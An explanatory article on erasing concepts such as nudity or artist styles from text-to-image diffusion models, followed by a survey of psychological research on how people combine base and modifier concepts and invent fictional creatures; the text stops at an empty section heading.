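# Base-plus-modifier concepts in generative models and their use in unlearning

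## Concepts in generative models and what it means to erase one

Concept erasure means changing a trained generative model, or the way it runs, so that it stops producing one chosen concept but keeps its other abilities. Most research on it concerns text-to-image models, which turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Target concepts include nudity, violence, the styles of living artists and the faces of real people. A developer could instead filter the training images and retrain the model, but this takes a lot of computation and only partly works. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training one such filtered model, Stable Diffusion 2.0, took 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts, version 2.0 still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from the earlier version 1.4.

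Many targets, the field's term for concepts to be removed, are compounds of a base concept and a modifier. "Nude person", for example, combines the base "person" with the modifier "nude". Whether a model can lose this compound and still generate a convincing person on a beach depends on how it represents the compound. An edit could remove nudity alone if the model represents it as a separable addition to "person", but if the two rely on mostly the same parts of the model, an edit to one will also affect the other.

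*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of erasure by dividing a prompt into the target text and the remainder, which suits compounds. If a prompt asks for a Van Gogh-style picture of a man walking through wheat fields, a model that has had Van Gogh erased should still show the man and the wheat, at the same quality, in some other style.

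### How a diffusion model turns words into a picture

Stable Diffusion, the family of openly available models behind most of this research, has three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, a denoising network (a U-Net) builds the image in compressed form, and a decoder expands the result into pixels.

The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers). It computes each embedding in context, so "person" in "nude person" has a different vector from "person" alone.

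The denoising network learns from captioned pictures. The training program compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and adds random noise to it. The network predicts that noise from the noisy latent, the caption and the step number, and training reduces the squared error of the prediction. Generation starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program subtracts a little of it, and the cycle repeats, often for 50 steps, until an image remains.

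At every step the words steer the image through layers called cross-attention. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, set out the arithmetic. Each location in the developing image supplies a vector called a query. Each token embedding c supplies two more, a key and a value, which the network computes with two learned matrices:

k = W_k c  and  v = W_v c

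The better a location's query matches a token's key, the more that token's value contributes to the location. For example, a patch that is becoming a face draws mostly on "person", while a patch of background draws mostly on "beach". The key and value matrices are a convenient place to edit because they convert every word of the prompt into a form the image layers can use. But they do not hold everything the model has learned about a concept. In the *Erasing Concepts* experiments, other layers added car features to an image even when the word "car" was not in the prompt.

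One further quantity matters for nearly all of what follows. At each step the model makes two noise predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. It can do both because training drops the caption at random some of the time. The guidance difference is the first prediction minus the second:

guidance difference = ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, t)

Here ε is the predicted noise, z the noisy latent, c the embedded prompt and t the step. Generation then uses an exaggerated version of it:

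guided prediction = ε(z, t) + α [ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, t)]

The guidance scale α is greater than 1 and is commonly set to 7.5. The guidance difference is the closest thing in a diffusion model to a direct measurement of what the prompt adds to the image. When Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues multiplied it by ten and decoded it, the result showed the patterns and styles named in the prompt.

A language model generates text one token at a time instead of denoising a picture. It turns its prompt into embeddings, passes them through a stack of layers, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats. The prompt and output pass through the same layers, so there is no separate component like cross-attention where an editor could intercept the prompt. Ordinary text generation also involves no comparison with an empty prompt. The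 two kinds of model overlap, though. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, work partly with image generators that produce picture tokens in sequence, much as a language model produces words. Editing techniques carry over too, as the closed-form method described below generalises MEMIT, a method for editing language models.

### Three families of erasure method

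*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny et al., 2026) sorts concept erasure methods into fine-tuning, closed-form editing and intervention during generation.

Fine-tuning means training the finished model a little further. The standard example is ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the method of *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, which needs only the name of the target and no new images. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy. Given a half-finished image, the frozen copy predicts the noise once with the prompt "nudity" and once with an empty prompt. Ordinary generation would add the guidance difference. ESD subtracts it, and trains the second copy to give the result whenever the prompt is "nudity":

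new ε(z, c, t) ← old ε(z, t) − η [old ε(z, c, t) − old ε(z, t)]

The factor η sets the strength. After 1,000 training steps, the model steers away from nudity where it used to steer towards it. On the 4,703 test prompts, the number of images with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134.

The effect of erasure depends on which weights the training changes. Tuning only the cross-attention layers, a variant called ESD-x, affects the image mainly when the prompt names the target, so it suits erasing an artist's style. The variant used for nudity, ESD-u, tunes the other layers because many prompts lead to nude images without mentioning nudity.

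Closed-form editing skips training and computes new weights from a formula in one step. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) motivates this approach by noting that fine-tuning is slow and can overfit or unintentionally degrade the model. UCE, the method of *Unified Concept Editing*, replaces the matrices W_k and W_v so that the embedding of "nudity" produces the keys and values that an empty prompt produced before the edit. For an artist's name, the substitute is a generic word such as "art". The edit takes less than a minute.

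Intervening during generation leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) adds a third noise prediction to the usual two, conditioned on a list of unwanted terms that includes violence, nudity and weapons. Wherever the user's prompt pulls the latent towards that list, the method subtracts a safety term. It skips the first few steps to preserve the picture's overall composition. According to *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), weak guidance of this kind fails to neutralise the unsafe concept, while strong guidance also suppresses harmless features. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can also delete the extra step.

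### The objective

Most of these methods pursue some version of the same goal. On the target, the edited model should behave as the original does on some acceptable substitute, the anchor. On everything else, it should match the original. UCE states this most openly, as a sum to minimise over the new matrix W:

Σ (over targets) ‖W c − W_old c*‖² + Σ (over concepts to keep) ‖W c − W_old c‖²

In each term, c is the embedding of a listed concept, and c* is the embedding of the anchor. The first sum is small when the target concepts produce the anchor's output, and the second is small when the listed concepts to keep produce their original output.

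Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "anchor" in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. In an example close to the compounds discussed here, the target is Grumpy Cat, an internet celebrity, and the anchor is "cat", so a request for Grumpy Cat should produce an ordinary cat. They generated 1,000 cat images from 200 prompts, changed "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts, and trained the model to predict the same noise for both wordings. They found that they also needed a second loss term, which trains the model in the ordinary way on cat images with cat prompts. The target prompt contains the word "cat", so changing how the model responds to "Grumpy Cat" can also change how it responds to "cat". A later section discusses which anchor to choose for a compound.

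Preserving other concepts is the harder half of the objective. Nobody can list everything a model should keep, so any preservation list is a sample. ESD's training target has no preservation term. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats preservation as a constraint, under which each training step may worsen the model's performance on the kept concepts by no more than a small tolerance. The tolerance is above zero because training otherwise tends to stall when erasure and preservation conflict.

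### Measuring erasure and retention

Two measurements, erasure success and retention, appear in nearly every experiment under various names. Erasure success is how often a detector does not find the target in images made from prompts that ask for it. Kumar and colleagues call this unlearning accuracy. Other researchers report the complement, the share of these images where the target still appears, so lower is better. Retention is how often the detector finds the requested concept in images made from prompts for other concepts. Kumar and colleagues report it separately for concepts of the same kind as the target (other objects, if the target is an object) and concepts of a different kind, such as styles.

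To test ESD on objects, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues made ten edited models, each with one object class removed. They generated 500 images per class and labeled them with a standard image classifier.

| Class removed | Target recognised, before → after | Other nine classes recognised, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6% → 0.4% | 75.8% → 49.4% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% → 10.4% | 77.4% → 51.5% |
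| Church | 73.8% → 54.2% | 78.7% → 71.6% |
| Average of ten | 78.2% → 12.6% | 78.2% → 63.2% |

Average erasure success is about 87%. Retention is 63%, but the unedited model reached only 78%. The edit only partially erased churches, as it tended to remove the crosses and leave the building.

Both measurements depend on the detector and the prompts, either of which can be unreliable. Kumar and colleagues tried a widely used benchmark's style classifier on four newer image models. It identified the requested style in only 2 to 6% of images from the unedited models, so they had to replace it. For *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote new, more varied prompts for unsafe content. The unedited model produced such content in 65% of images, compared with 34% on the older prompt set that most papers use. On the new prompts, UCE reduced this only to 60%, and ESD to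 34%. A good erasure score on a short list of prompts can therefore be a poor guide to how a model responds when people word their requests differently.

### Suppressing an output and deleting an ability

Even a perfect erasure score is not enough to determine what happened inside the model. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, point out that a diffusion model produces a coherent picture even when given a random string of letters. If a model responds to "dog" with a pleasant but irrelevant image, it may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or it may still be able to draw them but no longer do so in response to the word. Lu and colleagues call the first destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance.

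They tried to tell the two apart by searching for unusual inputs that might bring the concept back, giving edited models partly masked pictures to complete, and injecting extra noise during generation. ESD and UCE had done well when the prompt simply named the target, but under these probes they often produced it again. This counts against the original claim that ESD removes a concept permanently, so that even a user who has the weights cannot circumvent the removal. Some methods resisted the probes much better but did more damage to unrelated concepts, and a method that resisted one probe could still fail another. Later training can also bring a concept back. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) notes that work on erasure has given limited attention to whether it persists after someone fine-tunes the edited model for another purpose.

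If an edit only stops the words "nude person" from producing the image, the model can still draw one, and another method may get it to do so. Such suppression may be good enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers and can screen requests, but it protects much less when anyone can download the weights.

### An old model as the main test subject

Much of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model far behind current image generators. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) calls it the most widely used model in earlier erasure studies. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) still uses it to save computation. Wang and colleagues ran their comparison of thirteen methods on it, with smaller checks on two newer models.

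Newer systems such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 use transformers instead of a U-Net, lack explicit cross-attention layers, and add a second kind of text encoder. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) concludes that ESD, UCE and most similar methods do not carry over directly. Adapted versions run, but with mixed results. Kumar and colleagues measured 87% erasure success for UCE on objects in Flux, but UCE failed to remove Mickey Mouse from the same model in the *Push-Pull* tests. Exact percentages from Stable Diffusion 1.4 are therefore a poor guide to a current model, though researchers have studied the older model's internals most closely.

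## Compound concepts: how a modifier changes a prototype

Psychologists developed a precise account of base and modifier to explain how people understand combinations they have never encountered. Few people have seen a striped apple, but anyone can roughly describe one and pick the best example from several objects. People who have never seen one must work this out from what they know about stripes and apples.

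The account starts from prototype theory, which holds that a person's concept of a category includes a prototype, a summary of the typical features of its members, each with a weight. The prototype of "apple" includes being red, round and smooth, although a green apple is still an apple. Members that match the prototype well are more typical, and people categorise them faster and recall them more easily. A prototype differs from an exemplar, which is a particular remembered member, such as yesterday's apple.

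### The selective modification model

Smith, Osherson and colleagues formalised this idea for adjective-noun phrases in *Combining Prototypes* (1988). In their model, a prototype is a list of attributes, such as colour, shape and texture. Each attribute has several possible values, and each value has a number of "votes" that reflects how often people encounter it and how noticeable it is. Each attribute also has a weight, called its diagnosticity, that reflects how well it distinguishes the category from competing categories.

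An adjective such as "red" changes the noun's prototype in three steps. It selects the matching attribute (colour), moves all the votes on that attribute to the value it names, and raises the attribute's weight. The weight goes up because colour is the only attribute that distinguishes a red apple from a green one, whereas people use several attributes to distinguish apples from other fruit.

To predict how typical an object is, the model compares its votes with those of the prototype, using a rule from the psychologist Amos Tversky:

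similarity = Σ (over attributes) weight × (shared votes − votes only in the prototype − votes only in the object)

Smith and colleagues chose illustrative numbers to show the arithmetic. Suppose the prototype for "apple" has 25 votes for red and 5 for green, colour has a weight of 1, and a particular apple has 30 votes for red. The two share 25 red votes, the prototype has 5 green votes that the object lacks, and the object has 5 extra red votes, so colour contributes 25 − 5 − 5 = 15. In the prototype for "red apple", all 30 colour votes are for red, so the object matches it perfectly and colour contributes 30, or 60 once the weight has doubled.

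Shape and texture add another 6.25 in both cases, because "red" leaves them alone. The same calculation for a brown apple gives these rounded totals:

| Object | Score as "apple" | Score as "red apple" | Score as "brown apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red apple | 21 | 66 | −114 |
| A brown apple | −54 | −114 | 66 |

The model therefore predicts that a red apple is a better example of "red apple" than of "apple". Psychologists call this the conjunction effect. The effect should be larger for brown apples, whose score rises by 120, compared with 45 for red apples, because "brown" moves every colour vote and "red" moves only a few.

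### How well the model predicts people's ratings

For a real test, Smith and colleagues needed votes that they had not made up. They asked 30 students to list properties of 15 fruits and another 30 to do the same for 15 vegetables, and used the number of mentions as votes. They set each attribute's weight by how well it separated fruits from vegetables. A further 30 students rated how good an example each item was of a noun or a compound, from 0 to 10. Some of the average ratings were:

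| Item | Rating for the noun | Rating for the compound |
|---|---|---|
| Cauliflower | Vegetable: 7.37 | White vegetable: 9.04 |
| Tomato | Vegetable: 6.40 | Red vegetable: 8.50 |
| Pear | Fruit: 9.04 | Red fruit: 1.37 |
| Blueberry | Fruit: 8.34 | Red fruit: 0.47 |
| Strawberry | Fruit: 9.14 | Red fruit: 8.57 |

Cauliflowers and tomatoes show the conjunction effect, and pears and blueberries show the expected drop for items that lack the named colour. Strawberries, however, were rated lower as "red fruit" than as fruit, when the conjunction effect predicts a rise. Their rating of 9.14 as fruit left little room for a rise, but that does not explain a fall. Smith and colleagues left the fruit ratings out of this comparison because their fruits hardly varied in whiteness or length, which does not explain the fall either.

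Across items, the model's predictions correlated with the ratings at an average of 0.88 for the four vegetable compounds. The predictions failed for "white fruit" and "long fruit", where most of the items were poor examples. Two further studies used only "red" and "round", and the average correlations for compounds were 0.94 and 0.81. These figures are slightly inflated because Smith and colleagues chose the model's four free parameters to maximize the correlations. But the votes came from a separate task in which nobody rated typicality.

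The estimated boost to the modified attribute's weight was usually much larger than the doubling in the example. It ranged from 2.7 to about 39, with most estimates between 4 and 13. Even so, the base concept still influenced how people judged "red fruit". In the third study, ratings for "red fruit" correlated at 0.93 with ratings for "red" and at 0.65 with ratings for "fruit", each with the other's influence removed.

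Smith and colleagues also extended the model to adverbs, which multiply the votes on the modified value. "Very" multiplies them by more than 1, "slightly" by a fraction, and "non" by a negative number. The model therefore predicts that a blueberry, which scored 0.47 as a "red fruit", is a good example of a "nonred fruit", and students rated it 9.00. The model fit longer phrases less well, with the average correlation falling from 0.91 for an adjective and noun to 0.76 with one adverb and about 0.56 with two. "Slightly" caused much of the poor fit, partly because it can also mean "at least slightly", which makes even a strawberry "slightly red".

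### When one change brings others with it

In the model, a simple adjective changes only one attribute. Smith and colleagues themselves doubted that this always holds, since a brown apple is usually also more shrivelled and less sweet. Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, tested the assumption with spoons. People judged small spoons more typical than large ones, but judged large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones, so "wooden" had changed the expected size as well as the material.

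Smith and colleagues replied that people already know wooden spoons, so their ratings may come from memory and may not show how people build a new compound. They also suggested that the extra changes might be small or might follow in a slower second stage. The first reply is fair for wooden spoons, but it limits the model to unfamiliar combinations. The model would then cover many of the phrases in Smith and colleagues' own experiments less well than they would like, and they admitted that they had paid too little attention to familiarity.

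The model also has difficulty with modifiers whose attribute is missing from the prototype. The prototype of "fruit" probably contains nothing about orientation, so "upside-down fruit" gives the model nothing to change. Smith and colleagues suggested that people temporarily add the attribute and give it the named value, but could not say how a person finds the right attribute from the adjective alone. Invented creatures that gain a new body part, such as a horn, raise the same problem.

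### Typicality and the logic of "and"

In 1981 Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith, who later helped create the model, published one of the best-known criticisms of prototype theory. They examined what happens if typicality is a degree of membership and concepts combine by fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. The usual fuzzy-logic rule for "and" is to take the lower of the two degrees. If a guppy is a pet to degree 0.5 and a fish to degree 0.7 (made-up figures), it can be a pet fish only to degree 0.5. Yet intuitively it is a better example of a pet fish than of either a pet or a fish.

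The rule also fails for contradictions. If an object is an apple to degree 0.5, it is also a non-apple to degree 0.5, so the rule makes it an "apple that is not an apple" to degree 0.5, when the degree should be zero.

Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, replied that many of these problems come from fuzzy set theory, not from prototypes. They proposed supervaluation, which considers every reasonable way of drawing a sharp boundary around a vague word. No boundary makes the odd object both an apple and a non-apple, so the contradiction gets a value of zero. This answers the objection as Osherson and Smith stated it. The selective modification model avoids the "lower degree" rule by changing the noun's prototype before measuring typicality, so an object can score higher for the compound than for the noun.

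One of Osherson and Smith's examples is still a problem for the model. An object halfway between a block and a ball, and equally typical of each, seems a better "round block" than "round ball" because it is round for a block. But if "round" moves all the shape votes to round in both nouns, the object should score about the same for each. Smith and colleagues suggested leaving a few of the block's votes on square. The most typical round block would then not be perfectly round, but they did not test this prediction.

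People also break the rules of set membership more directly. *Emergent Attributes in Combined Concepts* (Hampton, 1996) describes experiments in which people often denied that chess is a sport but accepted it as "a sport which is a game". *Why Are Conjunctive Categories Overextended?* (Chater, Lyon and Myers, 1990) confirmed the tendency in four experiments. These answers make more sense if people compare chess with a blended prototype of sports and games than if they apply a strict logic of overlapping sets.

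### The pet fish argument

A goldfish matches most people's idea of a pet fish. But it has little in common with typical pets, such as cats and dogs, or with typical fish, such as cod and trout (Hampton, 2017). *The red herring and the pet fish* (Fodor and Lepore, 1996) defends a general argument against prototype theory that rests on such cases.

The argument is that people can understand an unlimited number of new combinations only if concepts are compositional, meaning that the parts and their arrangement fix the meaning of the whole. Prototypes are not compositional, since nothing in the prototypes of "pet" and "fish" yields a small orange animal in a bowl, so concepts cannot be prototypes. Kamp and Partee had hoped that prototypes failed to combine only in unusual cases, but Fodor and Lepore considered the failures "insuperable" even in trivial examples.

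In Fodor's alternative, often called the classical view, the concept "pet fish" contains only "pet" and "fish". Anything else a person believes about pet fish comes afterwards, from general knowledge.

Jönsson and Hampton (2007), in *On prototypes as defaults*, accept the second step and reject the first. They argue that to understand endless new combinations, people need rules they can apply repeatedly, and that these rules may draw on general knowledge. For example, a person who can form "apartment dog" can also form "apartment dog coat". The philosopher Jesse Prinz also defends prototypes by relaxing the demand for strict compositionality. The philosopher Guillermo Del Pinal rejects that compromise and argues that prototypes are compositional, given a different view of what word meanings contain.

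Much of this dispute is about what a concept is. Fodor and Lepore are closer to Jönsson and Hampton on where the typical features of a pet fish come from. Both pairs hold that the two prototypes are often not enough and that people have to draw on other knowledge. The classical view puts this in a separate, later step, but Jönsson and Hampton point out that its supporters don't explain how that step works.

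### Properties that people lose and gain

Hampton measured how often a compound's features depart from those of its parts. In the main experiment, people listed properties of the parts, such as "pets" and "birds", and of the compound, "pets which are also birds". Other people then rated how important each property was for each part and for the compound.

Most properties of the parts carried over to the compound. People kept those they considered necessary, so pet fish have gills because all fish do. They dropped some that were only generally true, such as migrating, which birds do but pet birds don't. They also added a few emergent properties, which are true of the compound but typical of neither part, such as pet birds living in cages.

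Emergent properties were rare in this experiment. Of the 174 properties, 3 qualified on a strict count and 11 on a looser one. Those 3 were about 8% of the 37 properties that people had judged unimportant for both parts. Emergent properties were more common for pairs of categories that overlapped little, such as pets and birds, than for pairs like machines and vehicles.

Combinations of clashing social groups gave a very different result. Hampton and two colleagues asked people about pairs such as an Oxford graduate who is also a factory worker. Of 63 properties that were false of both groups, people judged 22 (35%) true of the combination, including "lazy" and "disaffected". In an earlier study by another team, people asked to describe a Harvard-educated carpenter explained the clash with stories about dropping out of college or wanting to build fine furniture.

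Hampton distinguishes two ways in which emergent properties arise. Sometimes people remember exemplars. They know that pet birds talk because they have met parrots, and they could not have inferred it from what they know about pets and birds in general. At other times they solve a problem that the combination creates. Someone who imagines keeping a pet snake may decide that it should have no venom gland. Most of the emergent properties in the pet-bird experiment came from memory, so they are weak evidence of invention. Problem-solving dominated when Hampton asked 20 people to imagine impossible objects, such as a piece of furniture that is also a fruit. Some imagined a fruit that never rots, while others accepted that the furniture would need regular replacement. By a rough count, the 19 who finished produced about 170 emergent properties, compared with about 220 that belonged mainly to one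 of the parts.

Hampton's own model for compounds of this kind allows for both. As Jönsson and Hampton summarise it, people first pool the features of the two concepts and keep any that are necessary to either. They average the weights of the rest and drop the weakest. This part of the process resembles arithmetic on the two prototypes. People then use general knowledge to remove contradictions and fill gaps, and they may add features from remembered examples. These last two steps need information that neither prototype contains.

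### Does a modified noun keep its typical features?

A modifier seems to weaken the base a little even when the two don't conflict. Connolly, Fodor and colleagues (2007), in *Why stereotypes don’t even make good defaults*, asked people to rate from 1 to 10 how likely sentences like "Ducks have webbed feet" were to be true, then added modifiers that should make no difference to the feature. Jönsson and Hampton (2011), in *The modifier effect in within-category induction*, repeated the experiment with the same sentences and 29 students.

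| Form of the sentence | Connolly and colleagues | Jönsson and Hampton |
|---|---|---|
| No modifier ("ducks") | 8.36 | 8.31 |
| Typical modifier ("quacking ducks") | 7.71 | 7.51 |
| Untypical modifier ("baby ducks") | 6.91 | 6.59 |
| Two untypical modifiers ("baby Peruvian ducks") | 6.48 | 6.27 |

Connolly and colleagues took the drop as evidence against prototype theories of combination. If people build "baby ducks" by changing the age in the prototype of "duck", the webbed feet should stay the same.

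Jönsson and Hampton then showed 40 other students both sentences side by side and asked which was more likely to be true. In 60 to 69% of cases the students called them equally likely. When they did choose, they mostly picked the unmodified sentence. In 45% of the explanations for that choice, they said in effect that the modifier was pointless because the general statement already covered the case. Another 19% drew on knowledge, for example that bitter nectarines are probably unripe and so less juicy. Only 14% simply expressed uncertainty about whether the feature still applied.

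Features that people rated as more likely for the plain noun also tended to get higher ratings for the modified one, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.42 for the two kinds of untypical phrase. This would be surprising if people built the modified concept from scratch. Jönsson and Hampton conclude that people inherit the base noun's features by default, but with somewhat less confidence.

Some loss of confidence is reasonable, since baby Peruvian ducks are a small group and small groups can be unusual. But people lose too much confidence. In their earlier reply to Connolly and colleagues, Jönsson and Hampton report that people found "All strawberries have seeds" more likely than "All Lithuanian strawberries have seeds", even though the second must be true if the first is. They also argue that the selective modification model does not strictly predict that other features stay unchanged, because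 raising the weight of colour lowers the share left for every other attribute. That might explain the effect, though nobody had worked out whether the size is right.

### Compounds held together by a relation

The modifiers so far have named a property of the thing, but in many compounds of two nouns the modifier names something else, and the listener has to supply the connection. Hampton notes that "school furniture" does not mean things that are both schools and furniture. *Concepts and Categorization* gives the example of a "trout flashlight", which could be a flashlight for catching trout or one with a picture of a trout on it.

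Christina Gagné and Edward Shoben proposed that people understand such phrases by choosing a relation, such as "located in" or "used for", and that they think first of relations that are common for the modifier. "Mountain" usually gives a location, so people understand "mountain cloud" faster than "mountain magazine", a magazine about mountains. Edward Wisniewski proposed that people can also apply a property of the modifier to the base. A "shark lawyer", for example, is probably a lawyer who behaves like a shark. Which property people apply depends on what they know about lawyers.

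The selective modification model can handle part of this. For "apartment dog", a person could select the habitat attribute and set its value to "apartment". But Smith and colleagues accepted that people need general knowledge to see that "apartment" is about habitat. People then use more knowledge to infer that the dog is probably small, quiet and well behaved. Smith and colleagues hoped that a fast modification stage comes before a slower reasoning stage. Wisniewski's model uses background knowledge from the start, which seems more plausible for noun pairs because people have to work out which attribute to modify before they can modify it.

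### Intersective, subsective and privative modifiers

Linguists classify modifiers by what follows from the phrase. An intersective modifier picks out the overlap of two sets. For example, a red car is both a car and a red thing, so if it is also a gift, it is a red gift.

A subsective modifier keeps the thing inside the base category, but its meaning depends on that category. A skilful surgeon is a surgeon, but if she also plays the violin, she is not necessarily a skilful violinist. There is therefore no general set of skilful things that could be intersected with the set of surgeons. A prototype of "skilful" on its own is of little use, and people need to know what surgeons do to interpret "skilful surgeon".

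A privative modifier takes the thing out of the base category, so a fake gun is not a gun. Smith and colleagues discuss "fake apple", which keeps roughly the colour and shape of an apple but has a different texture, origin and taste. "Fake" cancels some features and preserves others rather than naming a value of any one attribute, and their model has no procedure for this. Words like "alleged" belong to none of the three classes, because an alleged apple may or may not be an apple.

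The boundaries are less sharp in practice than in logic. Even the shade meant by "red" depends on the noun. For example, a typical apple is redder than a brick but less red than a fire engine. The intersective analysis correctly implies that a "red car" is red and is a car, but it doesn't specify which shade to expect.

### Which compounds fit base plus modifier

The best fit is an unfamiliar compound with an intersective modifier. The modifier should name one value of an attribute the base already has, and that attribute should be fairly independent of the base's other attributes. "Blue apple" meets all of these conditions. People can set the colour to blue and leave the shape, seeds and peel unchanged.

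"Brown apple" and "wooden spoon" fit less well, because the change the modifier names makes others likely. The base is still recognisable, but an accurate description needs several linked changes. "Nude person" probably belongs in this group. The base is still a person, and the modifier concerns clothing, but it also changes what people expect about the setting. "Skilful surgeon" keeps its base too, but "skilful" has no fixed content that could be added to every noun.

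"Pet fish" has a simple logical form but fits the base-plus-modifier pattern poorly. Typical pet fish differ from typical fish in size, colour and home, and people know this mainly from having seen goldfish. "School furniture" and "trout flashlight" fit the pattern only after someone has supplied the relation between the two nouns. "Fake gun" fits worst, because removing "fake" leaves a real gun rather than the same object with one property fewer.

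## Fictional concepts: invented things built from familiar ones

A unicorn is a horse with a horn, so it is a base concept with one modifier, like a striped apple. But the horn is a new body part, so the unicorn's inventor also has to decide where it goes and what it is for. Psychologists have studied such decisions by asking people to invent things, and found that the inventions keep most of the typical features of the familiar category they are based on. Thomas Ward called this tendency structured imagination.

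### Animals for another planet

Ward presented the first of these studies in 1991. As Kujundzic recounts in *The Role of Mental Variation in Cognitive Science*, fifty college students imagined a planet similar to Earth in size, terrain and climate, drew an animal that lived there, and answered questions about its diet, habitat, sense organs and limbs. A large majority drew an animal whose left and right halves matched, with at least one major sense organ and one major kind of limb. When students drew a second member of the same species, they tended to change only its size.

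An Earth-like planet gives people little reason to depart from Earth animals, so in one of the experiments published in 1994, Ward told people to use their wildest imagination. They still drew symmetrical creatures with sense organs and limbs, according to Marsh, Ward and Landau (1999) in *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task*. Ward and Sifonis (1997), in *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, asked for creatures wildly different from Earth animals and got the same features. In a later experiment, 71 students imagined a planet very different from Earth. Of their creatures, 99% had at least one standard sense organ, 97% had at least one standard limb, and 91% were symmetrical.

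Ward found the same tendency in the creatures of science fiction writers, so it is not limited to students drawing for a few minutes. Writers may stay close to life on Earth so that readers can picture the creature. *Creative Cognition* (Birdsell, 2019) describes the same pattern in a small classroom exercise in Japan. Of 25 imaginary creatures, 88% had eyes and 72% had legs. Only a fifth had an unusual body shape, including a chocolate bar with eyes, arms and legs.

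*The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* objects that the task in such experiments itself brings known examples to mind. The objection has some force, because the word "animal" already suggests eyes and legs, and a drawing without either might not count as an animal. Examples do influence what people invent. Marsh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people first saw three creatures that all had four legs, antennae and a tail. These features then appeared much more often in their own drawings, even though they were told not to copy.

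The effect extends to features that people have only just learned. In Marsh and colleagues' experiments, students learned invented names for things in several categories. The fruit names, for example, all had one syllable and three letters and ended in "d". When students made up more names, they tended to follow the patterns they had seen despite instructions to avoid them, even when they could list the features they were supposed to avoid.

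### Which familiar thing people start from

In experiments published in 2002 on where inventions come from, 30 students listed the first 20 animals they could think of. The 71 students mentioned above invented an animal for another planet and then wrote down what had influenced them, and 45 of them (63%) named at least one specific Earth animal.

Inventors most often used the animals that came to mind most readily in the listing task. The correlation was about 0.7 with humans excluded. Other students' ratings of how typical an animal was of its category had almost no correlation with its use. People therefore seem to start from whatever they think of first, which may not be the most typical example of the category.

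Humans were the exception. Only one student in 30 listed "human" as an animal, but humans were the species most often used as a model, by 12 of the 71 inventors. This may be because people normally contrast humans with animals, while a task about aliens groups both as life on Earth.

Psychologists often call "dog" an exemplar of "animal", but "dog" is also a category with its own prototype. Most inventors mentioned ordinary kinds of animal rather than a particular animal they remembered. They chose a base more specific than the word in the instructions and then modified that base.

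The changes are easiest to see in an experiment where students invented a tool for intelligent aliens. About half of the students learned that the aliens had no arms, legs or similar appendages. Of these students, 72% named an Earth tool as an influence, compared with 64% of the others. But only 23% drew a handle, compared with 73% of the others, and 39% added a mouthpiece, compared with 1%. Many had apparently kept a familiar tool and replaced the part the alien could not hold.

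Instructions can weaken people's habit of basing invented things on familiar ones. When students invented fruits, 66% named a real fruit or similar plant as an influence. The figure was 62% among those told to be as creative as possible and 48% among those told not to feel bound by what fruit is like on Earth. These figures depend on students' memory of their own thinking, but judges who rated the drawings separately found them less original when students had named a familiar source, which suggests that the reports were broadly accurate.

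A single added feature can also change much of the rest of an invented thing. Students who were told that an alien had opposable thumbs gave it a more human form. Arms did not have this effect, although they bring humans to mind just as easily. Thumbs are more central to people's concept of a human, so this modifier also added other parts of that concept.

### Which parent supplies the frame

Many fictional creatures have two sources, so it is less obvious which is the base. Shen and Gil (2023), in *How to Build a Hybrid*, gave art and design students pairs of words for familiar objects and asked them to draw a hybrid of each pair. They analysed the overall shapes of the 356 drawings.

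Their account uses five general body plans, which they call schemas and define by properties such as parts, symmetry and orientation in space. They rank these in the order human, dog, car, knife and tree. Things without a schema, such as a sponge, come last. Three principles then determine the preferred shape of a hybrid:

- **Coherence:** a hybrid with a schema is preferred to one without. A cross between a dog and a sponge should therefore have a definite body plan.
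- **Accessibility:** the schema should come from one of the parents. The dog-sponge should be shaped like a dog, not like a car.
- **Height:** if both parents have a schema, the higher-ranked one wins. A cross between a dog and a tree should be a dog with bark or leaves, not a tree with fur.

Shen and Gil report that the drawings strongly supported all three principles. These principles describe preferences, and art students may have more practice than most people at making a hybrid look coherent.

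In the selective modification model, grammar identifies the base, so a "tree dog" is a kind of dog and a "dog tree" is a kind of tree. Shen and Gil's principles favour the dog's body in both cases because they refer only to shape. The base named in a phrase may therefore differ from the concept that supplies most of the picture. For any attempt to remove only what was added, what should be removed depends on which parent concept counts as the original.

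Hybrids can also gain properties that neither parent has. One of Birdsell's students drew a cat-like animal with gills and scales for a planet almost covered in water, and gave it very long whiskers for detecting the tide. Another drew a lizard with leaves for ears, which could hear and make energy from sunlight. Whiskers and leaves come from familiar things, but the students had to work out what those parts would do in the new animals.

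### Three kinds of fictional concept

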